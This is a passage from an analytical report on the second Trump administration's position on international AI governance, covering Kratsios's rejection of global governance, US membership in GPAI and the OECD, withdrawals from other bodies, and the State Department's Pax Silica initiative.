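Donald Trump returned to office about seven weeks after the Belgrade Council. His second administration has kept the United States in GPAI, and the OECD still listed the country as a member in July 2026. Yet the administration's officials reject global governance of AI in stronger terms than Trump's first administration used. None is known to have publicly explained how GPAI membership fits that policy. The best available evidence is what they have said about other international bodies and which ones the government has joined, avoided or left.

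### Kratsios's case for local governance

Michael Kratsios, who took the United States into GPAI in 2020, returned to the White House as director of OSTP. In February 2026 he led the US delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he gave the fullest account of the administration's position. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI governance has to meet the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and told other governments that they could put their own people first without joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

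He also objected that too many international forums on AI maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", citing the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual United Nations meeting open to all member states. He worried that the world would leave AI largely unused, as he believed it had done with nuclear power for decades. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not explain how, but the usual argument is that large companies can best afford to comply with complicated rules.

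Kratsios supported some regulation. He said people would not trust AI without policies to safeguard the public interest, and he wanted Congress to pass a national framework that protected children, workers and intellectual property. Otherwise, he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses.

He offered other governments American technology as the way to achieve what he called AI sovereignty. Under the American AI Exports Program, US agencies would help partner countries finance their purchases, and Peace Corps volunteers would help put the systems to use. A country would own the infrastructure and control its data even if American companies had built the system.

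Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) pointed out that countries worried about their sovereignty could find free Chinese models more attractive than a contract with an American provider. The export policy does help explain why the administration sees little use for international bodies. If most of the world runs on American systems, American standards will spread without negotiation, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes this as the administration's strategy.

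Kratsios had taken a similar position at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, where he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That wording is aimed at bodies that try to control AI, which GPAI has no power to do. His remark in New Delhi about "purely symbolic" efforts went further, because it could apply even to a body with no power.

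### The AI Action Plan and the OECD

The administration had criticised international bodies in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. According to the Atlantic Council, the plan's passage on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies lists the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the body that manages internet domain names. Chatham House's account also includes the United Nations.

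The plan supports cooperation among like-minded nations but objects that "too many of these efforts" have called for burdensome regulations, promoted "vague 'codes of conduct'" with cultural agendas at odds with American values, or been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov quotes the passage in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

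The complaint about Chinese companies hardly applies to GPAI or the OECD, since China belongs to neither. Kratsios made the same complaint about the International Telecommunication Union in 2020. The complaint about regulation applies only indirectly, because GPAI can advise governments on rules but cannot make them.

The administration did not say which codes of conduct it meant, but one of the best known is the voluntary code of the Hiroshima AI Process. The United States belongs to both the G7, which created that code, and GPAI, which works on the framework companies use to report how they follow the code.

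### Refusals and withdrawals since 2025

The United States declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CSIS notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance at that point. By September they had rejected it, and CSIS found that the United States alone opposed it at the Security Council. The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue.

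After initially staying away, the United States took part in the Dialogue's first full session in Geneva in July 2026. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP, spoke for the United States about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Kratsios had singled out this forum for criticism five months earlier, so an American official's presence at a meeting is weak evidence that the administration approves of the body holding it.

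Two accounts of the New Delhi summit do not show whether the United States endorsed its declaration. AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios spoke before the leaders' statement came out. The White House's official account of the visit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), does not mention a declaration. If the United States did endorse it, it was more willing to accept a voluntary text in New Delhi than it had been in Paris.

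Trump also had a clear opportunity to leave GPAI. In February 2025 he ordered the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported. On 7 January 2026 he told federal agencies to withdraw from the 66 organisations listed in his memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Neither GPAI nor the OECD is on the list.

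The list includes some bodies that resemble GPAI. The Freedom Online Coalition brings governments together to defend human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Neither can bind its members, and Trump ordered agencies to leave both. GPAI may still be added to the list, because he wrote that his review of the Secretary's further findings "remains ongoing".

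### The GPAI Council of February 2026

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the same morning Kratsios gave his speech. The OECD (2026) programme for the summit lists a two-and-a-half-hour session, closed to the public. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's science minister, co-chaired it. The Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members.

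Most of the priorities continued existing work, including the analysis of AI agents. GPAI also planned to develop a policy toolkit with non-member countries and to study how AI is changing agriculture. Some of this suits the American position quite well. Kratsios had urged developing countries to adopt AI in agriculture, among other fields, and the Commerce Department was starting work on standards for AI agents. The ministers also wanted more companies to take part in the Hiroshima reporting framework, which is much closer to what the Action Plan criticised.

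No available document shows who represented the United States, or whether anyone did. Kratsios was in New Delhi with Ambassador Sergio Gor and two under secretaries, Jacob Helberg of the State Department and William Kimmitt of the Commerce Department, but the White House account does not connect any of them with GPAI. DigitalToday, a South Korean news site, reported that Bae and Kratsios met before the Council and discussed AI policy and a technology agreement between their countries. That makes Kratsios a plausible head of delegation but does not show that he attended. No available document names an American who has spoken in GPAI's Plenary since January 2025.

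The Council ended with a summary instead of a declaration. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* page has one from each of the four Council meetings between November 2022 and December 2024, and none since. Governments have to agree on the text of a declaration, whereas chairs can usually publish a summary without negotiating every line. No source attributes the change to American resistance. It could have more ordinary explanations, since the meeting was short and took place on the margins of a much larger summit, whose leaders were preparing their own statement.

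Slovakia had planned a declaration for the previous Council. In December 2024 the ministers in Belgrade expected to meet next in Bratislava at the end of 2025. By May 2025, Slovakia had set the dates as 25 and 26 November and was planning a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide GPAI's work in 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). The programme was to cover computing power, energy, investment and safety.

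Slovakia held an AI meeting with the OECD in Bratislava that year, but it was mainly about education. *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (Ščepánová, 2025) reports that the Slovak education ministry co-organised the meeting and that participants came from more than 40 countries. The article does not mention a GPAI Council. The OECD does not list a Bratislava Declaration, so the Council either did not meet there or met without adopting one. No source explains why the plan changed.

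It is also unclear whether the United States still has the Steering Group seat it held in 2024, because the OECD's description of the group does not list its members.

### Silence on the OECD AI Principles

Kratsios announced American support for the OECD AI Principles in 2019. The administration is not known to have issued any official statement reaffirming or withdrawing that support since January 2025.

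The OECD's annual ministerial meetings would have been natural occasions for one. The OECD (2025) agenda for June 2025 included a session on AI governance and global collaboration but records no American remarks. At the June 2026 meeting, the OECD launched guidance to help companies put the principles into practice. USCIB (2026), an American business association, published a photograph from the meeting of two State Department officials and one from the White House National Economic Council. Its report mentions no American comment on the guidance.

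The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* nevertheless presents the United States as promoting "trusted" AI governance through the OECD's principles and the G7. This outside interpretation fits the first Trump administration better than the second. The Action Plan mentions the OECD in a passage that criticizes international bodies, and the administration's international statements on AI do not mention the principles.

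### Helberg and Pax Silica

Helberg has been the main advocate at the State Department of a different kind of cooperation. At an Atlantic Council event in early June 2026, he described the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure. According to Nextgov, he said officials were discussing this but had not decided how to proceed.

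GPAI and the OECD already do some work of this kind by collecting reports of AI incidents and encouraging governments to report them in the same way. Nextgov does not quote Helberg on either organisation, so it is unclear whether he would want to use them.

He has put most of his effort into Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. The OECD attended as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, so the administration was willing to include the OECD in a meeting the US controlled.

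Helberg opened the second summit, in June 2026, by calling Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). He also presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

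The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about a page long. Its signatories support regulation that favours innovation and plan to work together on energy, minerals, chips and private investment. The statement refers to trusted AI and the rule of law. It does not mention the OECD, and it leaves out human rights, transparency and accountability, which are central to the OECD AI Principles. The United States and 34 other countries signed it, according to Tanner and colleagues.

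Pax Silica's results so far are modest. In July the State Department offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, starting with a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds few tangible outcomes, and notes that critics call it unfocused and centred on the United States. At a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts also questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap. They said that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the most advanced American models.

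On 15 November 2026, ten of the countries went further by signing a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, the declaration provides for five working groups, including one on AI adoption, but creates no treaty obligations. Eight of the ten, including the United States, are also GPAI members.

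Pax Silica has some of the features that could make GPAI look weak to its critics, such as non-binding declarations and working groups. It differs mainly in its purpose, which is to build supply chains and sell technology, and in who controls it. The State Department coordinates Pax Silica, while in GPAI the United States has the same rights as every other member.

### Does the seat contradict the policy?

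There is a good case that the administration's rejection of global AI governance extends to GPAI. GPAI is part of the OECD, which the Action Plan names in its criticism, and it supports a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD writes that GPAI is expanding "to shape the future of AI governance and innovation globally", which is close to what Kratsios says he rejects. CSIS interpreted his Security Council speech as sceptical of voluntary agreements too, and the US refusal to sign the Paris summit statement supports that interpretation.

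Alternatively, the administration may not count GPAI as global governance. In 2020 Kratsios agreed to join only once he was satisfied that GPAI would not set standards or make policy. Officials in the current administration tend to cite other bodies as examples of what they oppose. At the June summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of "the myth of AI global governance" and named the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed. He did not mention the OECD or GPAI.

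This second explanation fits the officials' words better, but it is incomplete. An administration content with any body that cannot bind it would have had less reason to refuse the Paris declaration or leave the Freedom Online Coalition. Something else must distinguish GPAI, most likely its connection to the OECD. The United States helped write the OECD's principles, China is not a member, and American business groups have long used the organisation to argue for lighter regulation abroad.

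Staying also places little burden on the United States, and if it left, it would lose its veto while the other members continued without it. An administration that dislikes codes of conduct has more influence over GPAI's work on them as a member, and it could already be using that influence without any public sign.
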